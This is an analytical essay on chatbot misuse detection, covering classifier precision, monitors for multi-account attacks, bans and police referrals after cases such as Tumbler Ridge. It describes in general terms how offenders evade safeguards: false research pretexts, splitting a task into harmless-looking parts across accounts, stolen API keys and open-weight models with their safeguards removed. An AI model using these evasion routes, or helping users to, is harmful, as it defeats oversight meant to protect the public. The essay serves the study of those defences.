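Outside researchers usually can't test these systems. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (CeSIA, 2025) independently compares detectors that companies can buy or download. Some specialised products caught none of the plainly worded requests in highly dangerous categories such as weapons and hacking. Asking a general language model whether a prompt was harmful worked better. CeSIA ran most of its tests in early 2025, so the rankings are out of date. It also had no access to the monitors that the leading AI companies run on their own chatbots.

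CeSIA's test set included 990 plainly worded prompts, a third of them harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful. Such a mix makes sense for a test, because researchers need plenty of harmful examples to measure sensitivity. But it makes precision look far higher than it would be in use. Here is the precision of a single detector, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, on different mixtures:

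| Share of harmful examples | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.009% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 99% precise, but a customer with one malicious exchange in a million would get over 11,000 false alarms for every correct one. CeSIA avoids this problem by scoring detectors on their sensitivity and false-positive rate, which don't depend in the same way on the proportion of malicious exchanges.

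Small tests can't establish a low false-positive rate either. If a detector makes no mistakes on 330 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm. The prompts would also have to resemble real traffic, because a test full of harmless security questions will overstate the false-positive rate for the average user, and one full of cooking questions will understate it for a nurse.

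### What a bank knows about its customers

Banks get most of their alerts wrong even though they generally know more about the person behind an alert than a chatbot company does.

| Evidence | Bank | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checked documents, address, occupation | Often only an account, except for vetted customers |
| History | Years of transactions | Current conversation, sometimes recent ones |
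| Outcomes | A few replies from investigators and courts | Almost none |
| Cost of trying again | Fees, delay and money at risk | Seconds of typing |

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. A bank would have had much of the information about its customers' nationality on file, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone for more than two weeks.

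Companies have started to collect information about some professional users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a version with strong safeguards for everyone and a version with fewer safeguards that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for. Like a DNA company's customer checks, this moves many innocent specialists out of the group the classifiers have to judge. It should raise precision among the remaining users, unless malicious users also pass the checks.

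History is harder to collect because customers object to it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. A few months later, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention. Anthropic says it is replacing this with a system in which the customer stores the data and, by default, does any human review. That protects trade secrets, but it also means that a suspected user's employer may decide whether the suspicion is right.

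Chatbot companies almost never learn what users went on to do. German prosecutors tell the country's financial intelligence unit the outcome of some cases, but when a chatbot user closes the window after a refusal, the company can't tell whether they abandoned a planned crime or were only doing homework. The company can have experts or another model reread the exchange to check whether the classifier followed the rules, but that check, too, measures only the content of the conversation.

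Chatbot users often explain what they want and why, and the chatbot can immediately ask a follow-up question. Banks lack this kind of evidence because a transfer comes with no explanation beyond a short reference line.

But users can also try again very quickly. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute. If a detector stopped 95% of attempts and attempts were independent, a user would have an even chance of getting through within 14 tries. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true number could be much higher or lower. Users also learn at once from a refusal that an attempt failed, whereas banks keep their reports confidential.

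Someone who needs 14 tries also leaves 13 flags, which would look damning if the company could link them all to one person. Opening a new account may be enough to prevent that link. A virologist who asks about pathogens all day could also collect 13 flags, because whatever makes one of their questions look dangerous probably makes the others look dangerous too.

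## What happens to detection when chatbot users disguise their purpose?

Any detector that judges one message at a time becomes less accurate when users disguise their purpose. Companies can recover some of the lost accuracy by monitoring whole conversations or accounts, but this reduces users' privacy, and false alarms accumulate over the years. Companies cannot monitor users who switch to a model running on their own computer.

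### What "this is for research" is worth

A poisoner can type "this is for research" as easily as a toxicologist can, and a chatbot often has no other evidence of the user's purpose. Chemical sellers can ask buyers for proof of their trade, and DNA synthesis companies can look up a customer's laboratory.

Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a dangerous substance, and 100 of them mean harm. One in five of the honest people mentions research. The value of that claim depends on how many offenders have learned to make it:

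| Offenders who claim research | Likelihood ratio of the claim | Malicious people among those who make it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 2 of 19,982, or about 1 in 10,000 |
| 20% | 1 | 20 of 20,000, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 80% | 4 | 80 of 20,060, or about 1 in 250 |

At first the claim is reassuring, because people who make it are only a tenth as likely to be malicious as the average person asking. Once offenders make it as often as everyone else, it carries no information. If they make it more often, it becomes slight evidence of malice, although 249 of every 250 people who make it are still honest. A company that still trusted the claim at that point would help 80 of the 100 offenders, while one that refused everyone who made it would turn away 19,980 honest people.

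An admission of harmful purpose is much stronger evidence than the request alone, since few people type "I want to cause harm" unless they mean it, are joking or are testing the model. But offenders can leave the admission out, and if they did, a detector that relied on admissions would miss nearly all of them.

### How much the stated reason changes the answer

Hadley (2026) reports in *Guardrails Under Test* that models complied with 17% of terrorism-related requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same technical content. The figures come from a pilot benchmark of 27 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that Hadley directs. Of these models, 23 were open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run. Each request came in three versions,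 giving a harmful purpose, no particular purpose or a research purpose.

The team graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model. Compliance meant helping with the request instead of refusing it. In another 15% of responses, the model began by refusing but then supplied the content, which Hadley calls "hedged compliance". Only 57% of all responses were full refusals. The remaining 43% is more than the compliance rate even for supposed researchers, so the 17% and 42% figures probably exclude some hedged or partial answers.

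Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the averages weight all 27 models equally and these two complied equally often whatever the stated purpose, compliance among the other 25 would have risen from about 11% to about 38%, a larger relative increase than in the overall averages.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the benchmark, calls the results a conservative floor because the team tested only single questions in English and 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. Whether the 42% is a failure depends on the content. If a text is too dangerous for anyone to have, the stated purpose shouldn't matter and both figures should be near zero. If real researchers should be allowed to have it, some increase is right, because most people who claim to be researchers are telling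 the truth.

Some of the gap may also come from the admission of harm rather than the research claim, since the headline figures compare only the two extremes. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) tested a milder contrast with eight models. When the stated goal of a dishonest request changed from misleading people to improving a document, refusals fell only from 44.2% to 41%. That test used 13 requests, and its margin of error ranges from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6, so a moderate effect remains possible.

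Other experiments found large effects but changed more than the stated purpose. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. The models refused 79.4% of the most open requests and 28.3% of the most veiled ones. The veiled versions also made the misconduct harder to see, so a model could have missed it without believing any cover story. Newer models generally refused more often, but the gap remained. *DeflectBench* (2026), which asked four models for misleading arguments, likewise found that framing affected refusals much more than the topic did, but its framings varied the user's role, the requested format and the stated intent at once.

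Even when the purpose was plain, the refusals of the models in *SciIntBench* didn't closely match it. The models refused 90.5% of the most open requests from users who seemed naive about the rules, but only 76.2% of those from users who clearly intended misconduct.

Users who honestly state their profession can also get more refusals. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small open-weight models of the kind a law office might run itself to keep cases confidential. When the user claimed a legal role, such as defence lawyer, the models refused harmless requests between 2 and 20 times as often. A lawyer using one of these models would therefore have fewer harmless requests refused by not mentioning the job.

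### Disguises in real cases

Threat reports from AI companies describe people using false pretexts outside the laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty targets. The operators had claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and had split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

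A professional pretext may be partly true. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a data thief who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws. Both companies that paid were among those the thief had broken into and extorted. A background check on the thief's security research might have made the thief look more trustworthy.

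Offenders also change accounts and providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The 2026 edition adds that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company then sees only part of the activity, as a bank does when a launderer has accounts elsewhere.

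In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals carried out further attacks for about three weeks using a stolen API key, a credential that connects a customer's software to the model. A stolen key makes an attacker's requests appear to come from an honest customer, so that customer's good account history can help the attacker avoid detection.

We can't infer from these reports how common each disguise is, because they cover only people the companies caught, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable, not as typical. Anthropic separately counted 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week, but the number of users whose disguises worked is unknown.

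### Adding up a conversation

Just as banks add up a day's deposits to catch structuring, a chatbot company can judge messages together to catch a divided task.

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reproduces an example from a safety test. The tester asked about revenge on bullies and then about school stabbings, requested a map of a particular school, and finally asked where to buy knives in the same city. The chatbot refused, citing "the clear pattern of your questions".

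Suppose each of those four questions is five times as common among people planning an attack as among everybody else, and that the questions are independent. Asking all four then has a likelihood ratio of 5⁴, or 625. If one user in a million is planning an attack, the chance that a user who asks all four is planning one is about one in 1,600, so that user is still almost certainly harmless. In practice the questions aren't independent, because somebody writing a novel about a school attack might well ask all four.

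Monitors can rank such conversations quite well. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Given a harmful task split into parts and a harmless task, the type of monitor it proposes scored the harmful one higher about 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at timing, often raising the first flag before the agent had done anything harmful or after it had finished.

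The main results also used a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which is reasonable for comparing monitors but too high to use for policing customers. If one task in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught every harmful task at a 10% false-positive rate would be right about only 0.1% of the tasks it flagged.

### Spreading the task over several accounts

Monitoring conversations one at a time fails when no single conversation contains enough of the plan to reveal it. Brown and colleagues found that an ordinary monitor caught essentially all attacks that stayed within one session, but only about 20% of those that an automated attacker spread over several accounts.

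They then built a monitor that groups similar sessions from different accounts and has a language model review the most suspicious groups. In simulated traffic with 100 innocent conversations for each attacking one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor at the same false-positive rate of 1.47%. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests. The advantage shrinks as the share of innocent traffic grows, and that share is probably far higher in real traffic.

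The simulation had 27,200 innocent conversations for every 272 attacking ones, and the monitor interrupted about 400 of the innocent ones. If there were a million innocent conversations for each attacking one, the same error rate would mean interrupting 14,700 innocent conversations to face a single attacking one. A company would have to set a much stricter threshold for interrupting conversations, and would catch fewer campaigns as a result.

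The method also fails if the company can't tell which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that tracking users over time stops working when attackers can keep obtaining new identities that the service can't connect. They acknowledge that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy.

### Suspicion that never expires

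Keeping long records of each user's activity helps a company notice a plan carried out slowly, but false flags also build up in those records. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 2,000 honest conversations, and a frequent user has 500 conversations a year. If the errors are random, about 22% of honest users who chat this often will have at least one flag by the end of the year. If the company reviews an account only after three flags, about 0.2% of them will be reviewed.

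That rule protects specialists much less. If a toxicologist's work sets off the detector in 2% of conversations, the toxicologist will collect about ten flags in the same year and is almost certain to reach three. If the company instead resets the count at the end of each month, the toxicologist has only about a 5% chance of reaching three flags in a given month, but nearly a 50% chance of doing so at least once in the year. The monthly reset also helps an offender who spreads requests over several months.

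Brown and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when six people spent two months attacking their monitor. Ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many false alarms, so the team changed how the monitor stored and selected evidence.

Users also lose more privacy as the company uses more of their history. To judge an account, a company has to keep conversations, or notes on them, that may concern illness, debt or a divorce. Comparing accounts is more intrusive, because a stranger's suspicious request can then affect a decision about yours. Linking accounts reliably may require documents or phone numbers, which some users, such as dissidents and people hiding from a violent partner, have good reason to withhold. None of the experiments described here measured what these users would lose.

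### Leaving for a model that nobody watches

An offender can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model themselves, which leaves no account to ban and no company record of the conversation. Hadley points out that versions with their safeguards removed circulate on the same public sites as the originals, and that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

One could argue that this makes screening futile, because the most careful offenders leave while the companies keep questioning toxicologists and lawyers and catch only a few careless offenders.

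The other reading is that offenders who leave must accept a worse tool. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights that month. According to Hadley, it reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, so it fell short because it was less capable. Kimi K3 is also too large to run on a home computer, and removing a model's safeguards can damage its performance. None of these obstacles is permanent. Somebody with enough hardware could offer the public a version without safeguards, and a skilled attacker might complete the missing steps by hand.

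Many offenders still use hosted models. Anthropic's report covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, some of them run by experienced criminals and suspected state hackers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used VPNs to hide their location and reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer there. OpenAI had earlier reported that China's strategy for such operations emphasised locally run open-weight models. It couldn't determine why these groups had chosen ChatGPT instead.

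This is decent evidence that hosted models offer offenders something worth the risk of a ban, even if only convenience. It can't show what share of offenders stayed, because the companies never see the ones who left. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models and points to their stricter safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable was on sale for only part of the period, and Anthropic may have missed some cases.

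The argument that screening is futile is strongest for work that an older free model does well enough, such as writing abusive comments in bulk. Screening is more useful when a task needs abilities that only the best hosted models have, which may be true of a long attack on a well-defended network. Even then, it mostly delays misuse until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same.

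## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

An AI company can ban a user who seems to be planning an attack, but a ban only takes away the chatbot, so the company sometimes tells the police as well. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI referred users to the police more than 200 times between July and September 2026. It had typically done so 15 to 30 times a year, according to *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. If the third quarter was typical, OpenAI now refers at least 25 times as many people a year as before. It hasn't said what happened to most of them, so outsiders can't tell whether it used to report too few people or now reports too many.

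### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps from a worrying message to a report to the police, but gives no figures for any step.

| Step | What OpenAI describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Kinds of tool, such as classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists | How many users the tools flag, and how often wrongly |
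| Human review | Trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate | Numbers of reviewers and cases |
| Investigation | Staff assess the risk using "structured criteria", and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases | The criteria |
| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police of an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others | Who receives the referrals, and what comes of them |
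| Appeal | Users can appeal a ban | How many appeals succeed |

The reviewers have much the same limitation as a bank's analysts. They can read more of what the user typed, but they usually can't find out whether the user owns a gun, has a criminal record or lives near the school in question. The police often can, so a referral can add evidence that is independent of the chat.

OpenAI says its criteria are flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. This flexibility should raise sensitivity, since a careful planner may well leave out one of the three. It probably also lowers precision, because far more people write angrily about violence than name a place and a date.

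OpenAI has treated suicide differently. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Referring them would also have been impractical, since no police service could visit the million or so users who show signs of suicidal planning each week.

Less is known about Anthropic's procedure. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) criticizes the company's policies for covering what it may do but not who decides, how fast or by what threshold. The outline comes from a Florida arrest report, which describes automated monitoring flagging a user's messages, a human team reading them, and the company then contacting law enforcement. OpenAI follows the same order of steps.

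### How much can reviewers read?

In 2025 OpenAI described its reviewers as a "small team". The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* calls them a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

A rough calculation shows why reviewers would struggle. If a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and a detector flags one in 10,000 of them, reviewers would have 80,000 people to assess each week. At five minutes per person, which is quick for a decision that may involve months of conversations, the work would require about 167 full-time staff. A team of 20 could assess 9,600 people a week.

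The company would then have to leave most flags unread or raise the detector's threshold until it flagged only one user in 83,000. Either way, the number of staff would determine how much danger the company noticed. American authorities have fined banks for setting alert thresholds to match their staffing. No comparable rule seems to stop an AI company from doing the same, and outsiders couldn't detect the practice without knowing the number of flags.

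### The account OpenAI closed

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the company did not alert them because it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" its threshold then required.

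The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

O'Leary's letter also says that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account today. It says OpenAI consulted outside experts "several months ago", so work on the new criteria probably began before the shooting. OpenAI evidently didn't apply them in time to accounts it had already closed.

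An attack eight months away isn't "imminent" in the ordinary sense, so a reviewer who had correctly predicted the shooting could still have decided that the old threshold ruled out a referral. OpenAI's current policy still uses the word. If the policy now covers this account, OpenAI must be interpreting "imminent" loosely, and nobody outside the company knows how loosely.

It is unclear whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police might have found weapons, or only a teenager with violent fantasies and no plan they could prove. OpenAI has asked an American judge to move the lawsuits over the shooting to Canada, partly because police officers, mental-health providers and school officials there have evidence about its causes, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). OpenAI therefore seems to expect the conduct of these other institutions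 to matter in court.

The shooter's conversations will help answer the narrower question of whether they looked alarming at the time. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep them secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

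But to judge how strong the evidence in one person's chats was, we also need to know how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. In March 2026 Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review could supply that number. If ten accounts looked as dangerous as the shooter's and only she attacked anyone, one in ten such referrals would have been right. With 10,000 such accounts, it would have been one in 10,000. Whether OpenAI missed an obvious warning depends heavily on which figure is closer to the truth.

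### People the companies did report

OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories as evidence. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes both. One is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 on the condition that he wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son.

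The man had been detained for 54 days, so his detention began around June 20, and OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter in which it counted over 200 referrals. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. The complaint is reasonable whether or not the farmer is guilty, because a violent sentence can mean something different if ChatGPT had just asked for the next scene of a story.

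Anthropic's two known referrals came about six weeks apart. In one, on a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned him and told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. He later told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had not arrested him. The delay of more than three days is hard to reconcile with an imminent threat. The company was judging a threat to its own staff, so we can learn little from the case about how it treats threats to strangers.

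In the second case, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her after Anthropic reported her. She is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony, and told investigators that she used Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

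Whether the company was right about her depends on what it was trying to detect, as it did with the Americans who kept their cash deposits under $10,000. A conviction would establish that she made an illegal threat, but not that she was going to attack anyone.

Whenever a referral leads to an early arrest, the police may have stopped a killer or jailed someone who would never have acted, and the two cases can look the same afterwards. A hidden arsenal or a detailed plan would help to tell them apart, but the published accounts of these cases mention neither.

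### What 200 referrals can't show

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't break the referrals down by outcome or place, or give a total for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also didn't say how many accounts it had banned.

The number of flags would show how much of the filtering human reviewers do. If the 200 referrals came from 2,000 flags, reviewers dismissed 90% of the flags. If they came from a million, reviewers dismissed 99.98%, and a small change in how often they dismiss flags could add thousands of referrals.

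The outcomes of referrals would give a rough idea of precision, and missed cases would give a rough idea of sensitivity. Without either, the number of referrals is compatible with almost any level of accuracy. Suppose 20 ChatGPT users a quarter reveal a plan they really mean to carry out. At most 10% of 200 referrals that quarter could then be right. If 2,000 users do, every referral could be right, but OpenAI would miss at least 1,800 people.

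OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first will appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026, but the company hasn't committed to any particular statistics. It could easily include the number of flags and referrals, but reporting outcomes would be harder because it would need replies from police forces in many countries.

OpenAI could estimate its misses by working backwards from attacks, as British officials worked backwards from seized assets to find useful bank reports. It would look for the accounts of people charged with serious planned violence in a given place and year, then count how many it had flagged, reviewed and referred to the police. OpenAI did roughly this for one person after Tumbler Ridge. A systematic version would miss anonymous accounts and need its own privacy rules, but it would estimate sensitivity much better than a random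 check of dismissed flags, which would almost never turn up an attacker.

### Will companies report people to protect themselves?

AI companies increasingly face the incentives that drive banks to defensive reporting.

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits in April, and people who were at the school have since filed 30 more, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's safety staff recommended alerting the police and that the company overruled them. The plaintiffs in the newer suits blame its public-relations side. OpenAI calls the claim that its head of global affairs was involved "absolutely false" and says that public relations played no part. British Columbia has also sued for damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot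 Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over a different shooting, and Members of Congress (2026) have pressed both Google and OpenAI about users who confided in chatbots.

A missed attacker is also much more likely to be discovered than a missed launderer. Laundering can stay hidden forever, but after a mass shooting the police search the attacker's phone. As an invented example, suppose a referral costs $1,000 in staff time, and if a user attacks, there is a 50% chance that the chats become public and the company loses $100 million. A company that considered only its own costs would refer anyone with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of committing such an attack. A company afraid of such losses might therefore report users on very little suspicion.

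Lawsuits could also push companies to monitor users less. The Tumbler Ridge claims are strong largely because OpenAI flagged the account and its staff discussed it. A company that never monitored its users would have no ignored warning to explain, though courts could still find it negligent. A company might reasonably conclude that the worst legal position is to know something and do nothing, which it can avoid by reporting more or monitoring less. American banks can't legally choose to monitor less, as TD Bank found.

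Governments have begun to consider reporting duties. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers threatened to force changes on OpenAI through planned bills on privacy and online harms, according to The Logic. Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers to include chatbots in the online harms bill in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. In the United States, Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told NPR that it is risky to let companies regulate themselves rather than require them to report violent threats.

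Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act might already require AI companies to report some users. It requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than "imminent and credible" risk. It is debatable whether a private chat with a bot counts as hosting.

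The penalties for a needless referral are weaker. The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, lets the providers it covers disclose messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that an emergency endangers someone's life. Unlike an OpenAI ban, which a user can appeal, a police visit can't be undone.

Unlike a bank's customer, who never learns of the report, a chatbot user finds out when the police visit and may talk to a newspaper. Users who read the story may stop using the chatbot. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly argued for users' privacy when staff wanted to refer more cases, so the company has had some internal resistance to over-reporting.

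Most of the conditions for defensive reporting are therefore present, but the rise to 200 referrals a quarter isn't evidence that it has begun. OpenAI may have been reporting too little before, like many of the inspected Italian banks, whose reports didn't get measurably worse when they filed more. The 200 referrals, presumably spread over several countries, are also too few to overwhelm investigators in the way Takáts's model describes. A law that required every chatbot company to report, backed by heavy fines, could produce far more.

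### What happens when platforms report millions of cases

The nearest precedent is the CyberTipline, through which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, collects reports of child sexual abuse material. US law requires online platforms to report such material once they know about it, but not to search for it. Platforms that don't report it face fines.

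NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because NCMEC had begun to let platforms combine related tips. The 2024 reports covered about 29 million separate incidents.

OpenAI alone filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 300 times its recent rate of referrals for violence. The same page shows that governments asked for the content of users' conversations 146 times in those six months and made 28 emergency requests. OpenAI now seems to volunteer information about violence more often than governments ask to see conversations.

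Platforms can report so many images partly because they don't have to judge the user's intent. When investigators confirm that an image is illegal, they can add its digital fingerprint, or hash, to a shared list, and software then recognises copies with very few errors. Possessing the image is generally a crime whatever the person wanted it for, so a correct match is strong evidence of an offence.

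A list of fingerprints can't identify an intention to kill, because a killer may type a sentence that nobody has used before. New images are an intermediate case. A classifier has to judge them without a match, and it may flag a photo of a child's rash, meant for a doctor, as abuse.

Even when matching is accurate, the police still have many reports to sort through. For a 2024 study, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed investigators and platform staff, and heard estimates that roughly 5% to 8% of American reports lead to an arrest. They concluded that the main difficulty was telling which reports mattered most. A report about someone who shared a notorious picture in outrage can look the same as a report about someone who is abusing a child. The researchers recommended that platforms submit more complete reports and mark images circulating as memes, and that NCMEC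 get more money for technical staff.

A report that doesn't lead to an arrest may still help to identify a child. Police also lack the staff to pursue every good lead, so the share of reports that concern real offenders must be higher than 8%. But reports about violence would have all these problems, and companies would have no hashes of known material to check against. If the law required OpenAI to report every user who showed signs of violent intent, and one in 10,000 users did so each week, the police would receive over four million reports a year from that company alone.

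The Stanford recommendations fit the Dutch experience with bank reports, which were more useful when they explained why the bank was suspicious. A chatbot company could likewise send both sides of the conversation, explain what worried the reviewer, and include anything that might count against the suspicion. Police could then treat the report as a lead rather than a finding.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

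The argument for a low threshold is that attacks do terrible harm and checking is cheap. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people. If we value each life at $10 million and assume a referral gives the police an even chance of stopping such an attack, referring a real attacker is worth $40 million. Suppose a needless referral costs $2,000, for a records check and a polite conversation. Referring a user would be worthwhile if the chance of an attack were above one in 20,000.

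But the police sometimes respond more forcefully. If the average needless referral did $100,000 of harm, because some innocent people spent weeks in custody or faced armed officers at the door, the chance would have to be at least one in 400. A company should want much stronger evidence before it reports someone to a police force that tends to arrest first. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they consider this.

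Neither calculation includes the people who stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear being reported. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because it feels private, and a good answer may calm them down or persuade them to see a doctor. Suppose 100,000 such people confide in a chatbot and it talks one in 10,000 of them out of an attack, preventing ten attacks. If fear of the police silences half of them, the chatbot prevents only five, so referrals have to prevent more than five others to reduce the total number of attacks.

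No one appears to have measured this effect. It could go the other way, since the families suing OpenAI claim that ChatGPT helped the shooter. If a chatbot tends to encourage violent users, the only thing society loses when they stop confiding in it is the chance to detect them.

On this evidence, a company should report a user who names a victim or a place and claims to have a weapon, even if the threat is probably empty. Such messages should be rare enough for the police to check each one, and the police can often find out whether the weapon exists. The case for reporting angry or morbid users who give no such details is much weaker, because there are far more of them and a police visit is less likely to show whether they are dangerous. We can't use the Tumbler Ridge case to decide where to draw the line between the two groups until outsiders can compare the shooter's messages with those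 of harmless users.

A company can also tell someone other than the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. In April it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact for times when they may need support. A relative may know things that a reviewer doesn't, such as whether the user writes horror stories or has just lost a job, and a worried call from a relative does much less harm than a mistaken arrest. But relatives can also be the intended victims, as they were in Tumbler Ridge and allegedly in Brazil, so a company would need to read the conversation carefully before deciding whom to warn.

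## What should a chatbot do when it cannot tell what a user intends?

How sure a company should be that a user means harm depends on how it plans to respond. It needs fairly strong evidence to report someone to the police, because a mistake can do a lot of harm, but much less to leave one figure out of an answer. A short calculation gives a threshold for each response.

### A threshold for each response

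Let *p* be the chance that a user means harm, *B* the benefit of stopping a malicious user and *C* the cost of acting against an innocent one. On average, acting gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger, which means when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

A bank deciding whether to report a customer makes a similar comparison but counts only its own costs. For the chatbot, *C* includes the harm to the user.

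Suppose stopping a malicious user prevents 10,000 units of harm, withholding one detail from an innocent user causes 1 unit, and referring an innocent user to the police causes 1,000. Withholding the detail is then justified if the probability that the user is malicious is above 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01%. A police referral is justified if that probability is above 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 9%.

Among 1,000 users who each have a 1% chance of being malicious, on average ten mean harm and 990 don't. Withholding the detail from all of them does 100,000 units of good and 990 units of harm. Referring them all to the police does the same amount of good but 990,000 units of harm. A company that used one cut-off for both responses would therefore either call the police far too often or give away details it should have withheld.

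If one user in 100,000 is malicious, these thresholds mean that the company needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 before it withholds the detail and about 10,000 before it makes the referral. The topic of a question might be strong enough evidence for withholding the detail, but very little that people type to a chatbot could be strong enough for the referral.

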